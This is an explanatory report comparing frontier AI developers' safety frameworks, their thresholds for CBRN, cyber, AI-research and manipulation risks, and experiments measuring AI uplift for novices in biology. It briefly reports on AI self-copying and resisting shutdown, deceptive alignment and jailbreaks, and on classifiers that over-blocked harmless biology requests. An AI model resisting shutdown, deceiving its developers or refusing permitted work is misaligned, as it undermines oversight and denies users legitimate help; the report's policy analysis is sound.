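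In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the first of the three developers to treat AI research separately, listing autonomy and "Machine Learning R&D" (research and development) as two domains. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said the second was included because models capable of such research could help others build AI with dangerous abilities, and could cause a "rapid and unmanageable escalation" in what AI can do.

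OpenAI made the same separation on 15 April 2025, in the first changes to its framework since the beta version, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a full category with thresholds, while long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication became subjects for research. OpenAI argued that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track, and requires different tests. It thought its threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough.

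OpenAI's new definition of autonomous replication is also narrower. To qualify, a model has to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and cause severe harm, all without using an ability that OpenAI already tracks in another category. If a self-copying model brought down a power grid by hacking, the hacking would fall under cybersecurity. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it makes a convincing threat model harder to write, because other categories already cover the most obvious ways for such a model to do harm.

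The main argument for tracking AI research is that it could bring every other danger sooner. Suppose that models are twelve months away from being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that a developer needs six months to build safeguards, which leaves six months to spare. If AI then makes research three times as fast, the dangerous model arrives after four months, two months before the safeguards are ready.

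The example assumes that work on safeguards does not speed up. If AI accelerated that work threefold too, the safeguards would take two months and still be ready in time. So the argument depends on capability research speeding up more than safety work does. That seems likely for safety work that involves waiting for people, such as consulting outside experts or agreeing new rules with a government, but much less certain for writing and testing software.

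AI research also differs from CBRN in that the model would mainly help the developer's own staff, who mean no harm, rather than a would-be attacker. Any disaster would come later, through some other danger. Google DeepMind at first described this as a misuse risk, with malicious groups using the model to build their own AI systems. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) added the concern that a model at this level might take undirected action, and that developers would probably build it into their own process for making new models. Google DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

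OpenAI's required safeguards reflect the same difference. A model that reaches the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons needs protection against misuse before public release, as well as security against theft. For self-improvement, the lower threshold requires only security against theft.

### OpenAI's five tests

The 2025 framework also set five tests for deciding which capabilities belong on OpenAI's list. A capability becomes a "tracked category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if the risk it creates passes all five. OpenAI said that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed the tests.

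- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021. "The same" includes the scale, the cost and the kind of attacker.
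- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Capabilities that don't meet all the criteria for tracking but could still contribute to severe harm may become "research categories". OpenAI studies these and tries to develop better threat models and tests for them, but doesn't set the same kind of thresholds for them.

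Criminals and states were hacking computers long before 2021, so cyber attack passes the net-new test only because AI could change its scale, its cost or who can do it. By that reasoning, almost anything that AI makes much cheaper is net new, so the test is easier to pass than its name suggests.

Severity is the test that AI research might fail. OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", but described the consequences only as hard to predict and possibly severe. Faster research doesn't kill anyone directly, but it passes the test if a threat model can include the other dangers it would bring closer. This is a reasonable reading, since the test doesn't require the harm to be direct.

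### Why persuasion left

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, one of the four original categories, without making it a research category. The company said that many of the problems require solutions from society as a whole and that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI did not go through the five tests one by one, but some of them are hard for persuasion to meet.

Severity is the main obstacle for persuasion. Mass-produced falsehoods might swing an election, but that harm is hard to express in deaths or dollars. The last test is also a problem, because opinions usually change slowly enough for journalists, opponents and courts to respond. Measurement is only partly possible. An experiment can show whether a conversation with a model changed someone's mind, but the effect on a whole country is much harder to infer. Persuasion does better on the net new test, since a model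 can produce tailored arguments for millions of people at almost no cost.

OpenAI took a different view in 2023, when it wrote that a model at the critical level would be "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Its definition of catastrophe has hardly changed since. Both the beta version and the new one refer to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or to severe harm or death, though the beta version said "many individuals" where the new one says "thousands". OpenAI therefore raised the bar mainly by applying the definition more strictly and adding the test about speed and remedies.

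Whether persuasion belongs on such a list depends largely on whether political damage counts as severe in itself. Shevlane and colleagues included disruption of the social and political order among their extreme risks, with significant erosion of public discourse as one example, so they listed both persuasion and political strategy. OpenAI's definition does not include this kind of disruption, which makes it too narrow for anyone who thinks the loss of a functioning democracy is a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

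OpenAI still works on persuasion risks after removing the category from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists rules for how OpenAI's models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. But a model's skill at persuasion can no longer trigger the framework's requirement for safeguards before release.

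### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research categories, which split the CBRN group in two. Almost all of its reasons concerned nuclear weapons. Basic design information is public, but the knowledge needed to make a working bomb is extensive and classified. Building one also requires fissile material, such as highly enriched uranium, and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study the problem outside a classified setting.

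Nuclear weapons meet the criteria for severity and speed, and a small group building one with a model's help would also be new. They fail on measurement because a company without access to the secret information cannot write a good test or mark the answers. Plausibility is also weak, at least for a small group, because the group would still need uranium, which a model cannot supply.

The measurement test depends on a company's ability to examine a danger, which doesn't affect how large the danger is. Still, the test makes sense for a list of thresholds, because a nuclear threshold gives little protection if OpenAI can't tell whether a model has crossed it. OpenAI promised to continue the research and consult the US government, which is a better use of its effort, provided it leads to tests by people with the necessary clearance.

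OpenAI's explanation does not really cover radiological weapons. A dirty bomb needs no fissile material and much less secret knowledge than a nuclear weapon. Researchers can test the planning stages, where the Amazon study confirmed its one material gain. Severity would be the stronger reason for leaving radiological weapons off the main list, because the radiation from a dirty bomb would seldom kill anyone. Even that reason is uncertain, since contamination of a major city could be extremely expensive. OpenAI said only that nuclear risks are probably much more severe, and that its work on nuclear risks would inform its work on radiological ones.

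The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building these weapons, and it tests whether they do. But it no longer sets a level of nuclear or radiological ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's list grew instead

Google DeepMind was widening its list while OpenAI was narrowing its own. In 2024, Google DeepMind's only weapons domain was biosecurity. It already tested models for chemical, radiological and nuclear abilities, but described these only as candidates for inclusion in the framework. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) issued a second version that addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that a model might only appear to share its developer's aims. By the third version that September, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covered all four CBRN fields and no longer had a separate domain for autonomy.

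The third version also added "harmful manipulation", five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The new threshold covered models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. Flynn and colleagues said it built on Google DeepMind's research into how AI systems manipulate people. The company called the threshold exploratory and the research behind it "nascent".

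OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have agreed about the facts more than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also accepted that manipulation does harm more slowly than some other dangers and that society can defend itself. But it used these points to argue against very costly security for such models, whereas OpenAI used similar ones to argue against having a category at all. Google DeepMind's approach keeps an uncertain danger under regular review, but a threshold based on immature research may be too vague for anyone to say when a model has crossed it.

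In 2025, Anthropic still had thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group, but the thresholds in its July 2026 policy name only chemical and biological weapons. The policy gives no reason for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. It mentions weapons development among the fields in which automated research could threaten international security, and that could in principle include nuclear weapons, but of those fields, Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now.

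The table compares the latest of these lists. OpenAI's dates from 2025, but in a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, the company said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The Google DeepMind column follows the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also added a lower tier of thresholds to catch less extreme risks earlier.

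| Danger | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Threshold | None |
| Cyber attack | Threshold | Threshold | None |
| AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion or manipulation | None | Threshold | None |
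| AI acting against its developer's wishes | Research only | Threshold | Threshold |

Only two rows have a threshold in every column: biological and chemical weapons, where the idea of uplift began, and AI research, which none of the 2023 government lists included. All of those lists included cyber attack, yet Anthropic has no separate threshold for it. The company says that its policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that it handles other concerns elsewhere, so it may still address hacking outside the policy. Because developers set thresholds for different risks, two that each report a model is below all their thresholds may have ruled out different things.

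## How do developers define the chemical and biological threshold today?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon each define a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but the definitions differ in almost every clause. A model could therefore cross some of these thresholds and not others.

The table compares the definitions. Anthropic's took effect in July 2026, and the company still listed that version as current in December. OpenAI's date from April 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, repeats them almost word for word. Google DeepMind's are from April 2026. The Meta row follows the second version of the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The Amazon row takes the definition from those the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, and the promise of safeguards from METR's quotation.

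| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Weapon | Size of the help | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | None stated | Chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophe | "significantly help" them make or obtain it, and deploy it | ASL-3 protections or stronger |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | New chemical or biological, potentially as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Stands in for a world-leading specialist | ASL-3 protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
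| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make it | Security against theft, and protection against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | None stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or any regulated or new biological one if the model works alone | Enables the expert, or does the full engineering or synthesis itself | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
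| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Any CBRN | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Security level 2+, and a safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind, lower tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Any CBRN | "material risk" of attacks with significant but not severe harm | An assessment of the remaining risk before release |
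| Meta, High | People with low or moderate skill for medium-impact weapons, highly skilled groups for worse ones | No general-purpose AI | Known chemical or biological, or new biological | "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario | Safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower before release |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research and tools | Any CBRN | "material uplift", enough to "reliably produce and deploy" it | "appropriate safeguards" |

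Under its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI models, to screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and pays outsiders who find them. It guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the other protections.

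Google DeepMind's "security level 2+" is meant to stop insiders and well-funded groups from stealing a model, but not the best state hackers. The company reasons that the actors with the most to gain from CBRN help are unlikely to be skilled at stealing models. However, a more skilled thief could steal the model and publish it, which would let anyone use it.

### Known weapons and new ones

Most of these policies treat novices making known weapons and skilled teams making new ones as separate dangers. The worry with novices is how many more people will gain an ability that specialists already have. A skilled team may gain an ability that nobody had before, and vaccines or detectors designed for known agents may not work against its new weapon.

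OpenAI treats help with new weapons as much more serious than help with known ones. It can release a High model once the safeguards are good enough, but it would stop development if a model reached Critical. Microsoft's policy, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, puts the two dangers on the same level. A model is "critical" if it gives an expert meaningful uplift with a highly dangerous new threat, or if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known one. There is a good case for Microsoft's approach, because people without expertise vastly outnumber experts and some known agents could already start a pandemic.

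Google DeepMind's two levels differ in the amount of harm, not in whether the weapon is new. Amazon's threshold covers only help given to non-experts. Magic, a smaller developer, has a single biological threshold. A model crosses it by helping either a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent or an expert make a novel one.

The usual two steps do not cover skilled people who want to make a known weapon. A model may help them without helping novices, because a beginner may not understand advice that is useful to a virologist. According to METR, OpenAI found that its o1-preview and o1-mini models could help experts plan how to make known biological threats. OpenAI rated both models "medium", a level it dropped in its 2025 framework. Meta covers this case with a separate outcome, in which a well-resourced, highly skilled group produces a high-impact agent at scale or upgrades a weaker agent to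 have the same impact.

OpenAI also combines chemical and biological weapons in one category, but it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both. It does this because biological weapons could do more harm. A model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology could therefore cross the threshold without OpenAI noticing.

### Agreement about novices, but not about "significant"

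In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds were mostly "slight variations" on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum called this an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift".

Google DeepMind's current wording fits that consensus less well than the version the Forum looked at. The earlier version also described the actor by resources, but it required that the model "significantly assist" with scientific protocols. The new levels drop that phrase and depend on expected harm. They also include no criterion for expertise, so a trained biologist with little money would count as a low-resourced actor despite not being a novice.

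The Forum complained that words such as "significant" had no agreed meaning, which makes it harder to compare companies' safety results. It suggested that developers agree on what these words mean. None of the definitions in the table gives a number for the amount of help.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the High level is broad enough to cover both a model that enables 0.01% of novices to make a weapon and one that enables all of them. If 10,000 novices tried, one would succeed with the first model and all 10,000 with the second.

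The Forum thinks crossing the threshold should mainly lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon. It also doubts that any single test could show whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends checking separately whether a model helps with ideas, acquisition, design and release, and whether it can do biological research by itself.

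### One invented result under three definitions

In a hypothetical study, researchers ask science graduates to complete a harmless task that stands in for producing a known biological agent capable of killing thousands of people. They give different groups different resources and count the successes.

| Resources | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 4% |
| Today's tools without generative AI | 5% |
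| All of today's public tools, including rival AI models | 17% |
| The same public tools plus the model under test | 20% |

Under OpenAI's High definition, the model very probably crosses the threshold, because the graduates' 20% success rate is five times the 4% they would have achieved with the tools of 2021.

The model does not cross Amazon's threshold. Amazon's definition compares the model with other public tools. If those include rival models, the gain is only three points, short of the ten-point rule that Amazon's researchers used in their study. The graduates also fail four times out of five, so they do not succeed "reliably", as the definition requires.

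Against Google DeepMind's baseline, which excludes generative AI, the model raises the success rate by 15 points. But Google DeepMind's definition concerns expected harm, so the level the model reaches also depends on the weapon. The model probably reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if the weapon could kill thousands, but the same success rates might put it only at the lower tracked level if the weapon is likely to kill a few dozen.

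The choice of baseline has the largest effect here. The Forum warns that if the baseline includes each new generation of tools, models can become much more dangerous while each one appears to add little. Suppose the success rate starts at 5% and five developers release models in turn, each adding three points. The rate reaches 20%, yet no single release looks significant. Using a fixed year as the baseline avoids this, though the Forum worries that it may become too rigid as the world changes. Once a capable model is freely available without safeguards, restricting a similar one prevents little harm.

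Google DeepMind decides whether a model has reached the level by comparing it with the baseline without generative AI, so its finding about what the model can do doesn't depend on what competitors have released. It considers rival models only afterwards, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Can a model stand in for a specialist?

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific in the table. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons.

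To apply this test, evaluators imagine a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. The team wants to complete a whole project, from designing an agent and checking that it works to preparing it for use and spreading it. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic's footnote suggests "hundreds"). The model has crossed the threshold if the team could use it instead of the specialist.

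Because the test describes a role, evaluators can ask what these specialists know and check whether a model can supply it. This is more concrete than deciding whether help is "significant". But the test works only if Anthropic is right about the barrier. If teams fail mainly because they run out of time or laboratory capacity, a model could remove that obstacle without replacing a specialist.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic's wording now covers only substitution for a specialist and excludes other ways a model could help. If a team already had its specialist and a model cut the project from four years to one, the model would seem to fall outside Anthropic's definition because it hadn't replaced anyone. It would probably count under Meta's, which covers a well-resourced group that can "meaningfully accelerate" work on a new biological agent.

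The required scale of harm also makes it hard to imagine a chemical weapon that would meet the threshold. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, and chemicals don't spread from person to person.

Anthropic would not have to stop if a model crossed this threshold, whereas OpenAI would have to stop at its Critical level. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect such models well enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, with security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but says it cannot commit to this on its own. Under its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses.

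### How models came to be over the line

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. According to METR, OpenAI had already described models such as its deep research tool as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats.

Anthropic was the first developer to act, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the known-weapon threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. gentic.news, a site that covers AI, describes the decision as made "despite threshold uncertainty".

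OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, again as a precaution. In its May 2026 document, OpenAI confirmed that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

Google DeepMind formalizes the same precaution by setting an "alert threshold" below each critical level, to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1, though Google DeepMind did not conclude that the model had reached the level itself. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the company decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert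 threshold instead.

These decisions are therefore weaker evidence of danger than they sound. OpenAI says that a high score on some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached the threshold. Developers can still reasonably treat a model as having reached it when a mistake could kill thousands of people, as long as nobody reports the rating as a measurement of uplift.

The precaution also hinders legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

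Safeguards can also have gaps that the policy does not reveal. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months in its contractors' chats with its models. Anthropic disclosed this itself in a risk report.

By 2026 the harder question for Anthropic was whether its models had crossed the threshold for new weapons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known weapons but judged that it did not cross the threshold for new ones. Anthropic made the same judgement "with some uncertainty" about the later Claude Fable 5.1, and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

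Anthropic seems to have applied a different burden of proof to Fable 5.1 than to Opus 4. Being unable to rule out the danger was enough for it to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold, but it concluded that Fable 5.1 was below the threshold despite some uncertainty. The practical difference may be small, since Anthropic introduced protections for both thresholds when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to gentic.news.

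The new-weapon judgement is also hard for outsiders to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, points to Anthropic's dependence on evaluations that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test it knew of for this threshold, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May 2026. Human studies are slow to repeat for each release, and if only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, recruiting enough of them for a comparison will be hard. The gentic.news article argues that these measurement gaps bias the verdict towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels that would call for caution before anyone could prove that a model had crossed the threshold.

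## What have experiments on CBRN uplift found?

AI models have helped novices a great deal with written biology problems, but much less with laboratory work. Nearly all of this evidence is about biology, and the largest biology studies tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced.

### The first trials

RAND ran one of the first controlled experiments, using models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in how workable they were (p = 0.64), according to a survey of earlier work by Gupta and colleagues. If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The teams used public versions of the models and had some trouble with refusals, so the study showed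 little about what a model without safeguards could do.

OpenAI's January 2024 study gave 50 biology experts and 50 students either internet access alone or internet access plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. A study that measures many outcomes will usually find a few differences by chance, so OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. After that correction, no gain was statistically significant.

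Anthropic then ran several small trials. Gupta and colleagues list them alongside the two earlier studies:

| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, models of summer 2023 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written biological tasks | Mild gain at most, not significant after correction |
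| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53 times the score with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the result of the last trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. But in a group of eight to ten, one or two unusually able people can change the ratio considerably, and Gupta and colleagues list no statistical test for it. The ratio also doesn't show whether any of the plans would have worked. Anthropic's laboratory trial was too small to contradict the planning result, but larger studies later found the same contrast between writing and laboratory work.

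In 2026 Anthropic tested trained biologists as well as novices. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions on virology or molecular biology. Others were long coding and design tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding. They worked either with the internet alone or with several leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

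People with the models did better on seven of the eight sets. The paper's main finding is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. (The interval is, roughly, the range of true values that are compatible with the data.)

The figure of 4.16 appears to be a ratio of odds, not of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.22, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%, close to the estimate. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. That is still a large gain, but the assisted novices got more than four out of five answers wrong.

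Novices with AI nevertheless beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On the fourth test, which covered molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. These comparisons may favour the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

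The models did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. About 83% of the assisted novices tried to check what the models told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices who check a model's answers may not be able to tell which ones are wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was an exception. Assisted novices scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of people and models working together. But the difference could also have arisen because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to end data collection for that test early.

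In one long virology task, people without AI scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the scientific paper describing the relevant method, so they had much less to search for. This suggests that part of the uplift on the other tasks came from AI helping people find the right knowledge. But the researchers had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence for any explanation.

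### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a much larger test of practical work between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

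Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks stood in for steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Active Site registered this measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

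Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

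The secondary results gave more evidence that AI helped. People with AI succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

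The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do before the trial. They estimated that AI would increase success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They calculated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

AI also seemed to help people get further into tasks they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of assembling DNA. The estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. Partial progress might lead to success for someone with more than eight weeks, but the trial could not test this.

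Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial also left out much of what a real project would require. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they carried out the steps separately rather than as one procedure. Some steps, especially DNA assembly, were simpler than the real ones.

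The main result surprised most specialists. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict it before anyone knew the outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but all three expected AI to help much more than it did.

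Learning the result changed their views on the wider danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems reasonable, since the trial tested a few steps of one route to such an outbreak, and the survey question also covered accidents.

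### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

A common explanation for the weak laboratory result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. If this is the main obstacle, newer models may not make much difference, even if their written advice is better.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis, complicates this explanation. It examines participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, focusing on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them.

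In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so laboratory skill appeared to be the main problem. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than 12 out of 56 (21%).

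The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the recount shows that many participants failed before their manual skill became the deciding factor. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

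SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that did this analysis with RAND, has also questioned how much protection inexperience offers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results partly support this. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But fewer than 7% of the novices without AI completed all three core tasks, even with a laboratory and materials provided. Inexperience was a substantial barrier over eight weeks, though it might be weaker over a year.

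### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, from December 2025, describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which takes about three days. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

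On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who did not have AI. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, the total for the AI group was four. The paper is inconsistent about the internet group's total. It reports that one more person succeeded, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

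Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. The pilot was more useful for showing what goes wrong when people work with models. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so detailed that people lost time reading them.

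### Amazon's test of all four weapons

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon had people write attack plans for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, using an unnamed model that the company had not yet released. They report 527 usable entries, although the group sizes in their results add up to 531.

For each weapon, the researchers formed three groups, most of them with about 45 entries. One group wrote a plan with only a search engine. Another used the model from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This design separates help with writing a new plan from help with revising an existing one, since a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

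At least two technical experts and two operational experts, who specialized in subjects such as terrorism or law enforcement, rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in all, but its conclusion gives the total as 67. Both numbers would be right if 11 people graded both the radiological and nuclear plans and were counted twice in the 78. According to the paper, those two groups of graders largely overlapped.

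Only radiological plans met the study's joint criterion, which required a significant gain of at least 10% of the scale on the same measure for both new and revised plans. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as "slightly above" the threshold. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filter. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

The joint test makes false alarms less likely, but it can miss real uplift, because a model that is bad at revising plans can still help an attacker who has no plan. In practice, the results for new and revised plans moved significantly in opposite directions for at least one kind of weapon. For chemical weapons, the model's help with the operational side of revised plans came close to the threshold, while the technical side showed no gain.

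The study's other measures were even less consistent with its verdict on uplift:

| Weapon | Instruction rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon or material | Threshold from past cases | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | Not confirmed |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | Not confirmed |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Confirmed |
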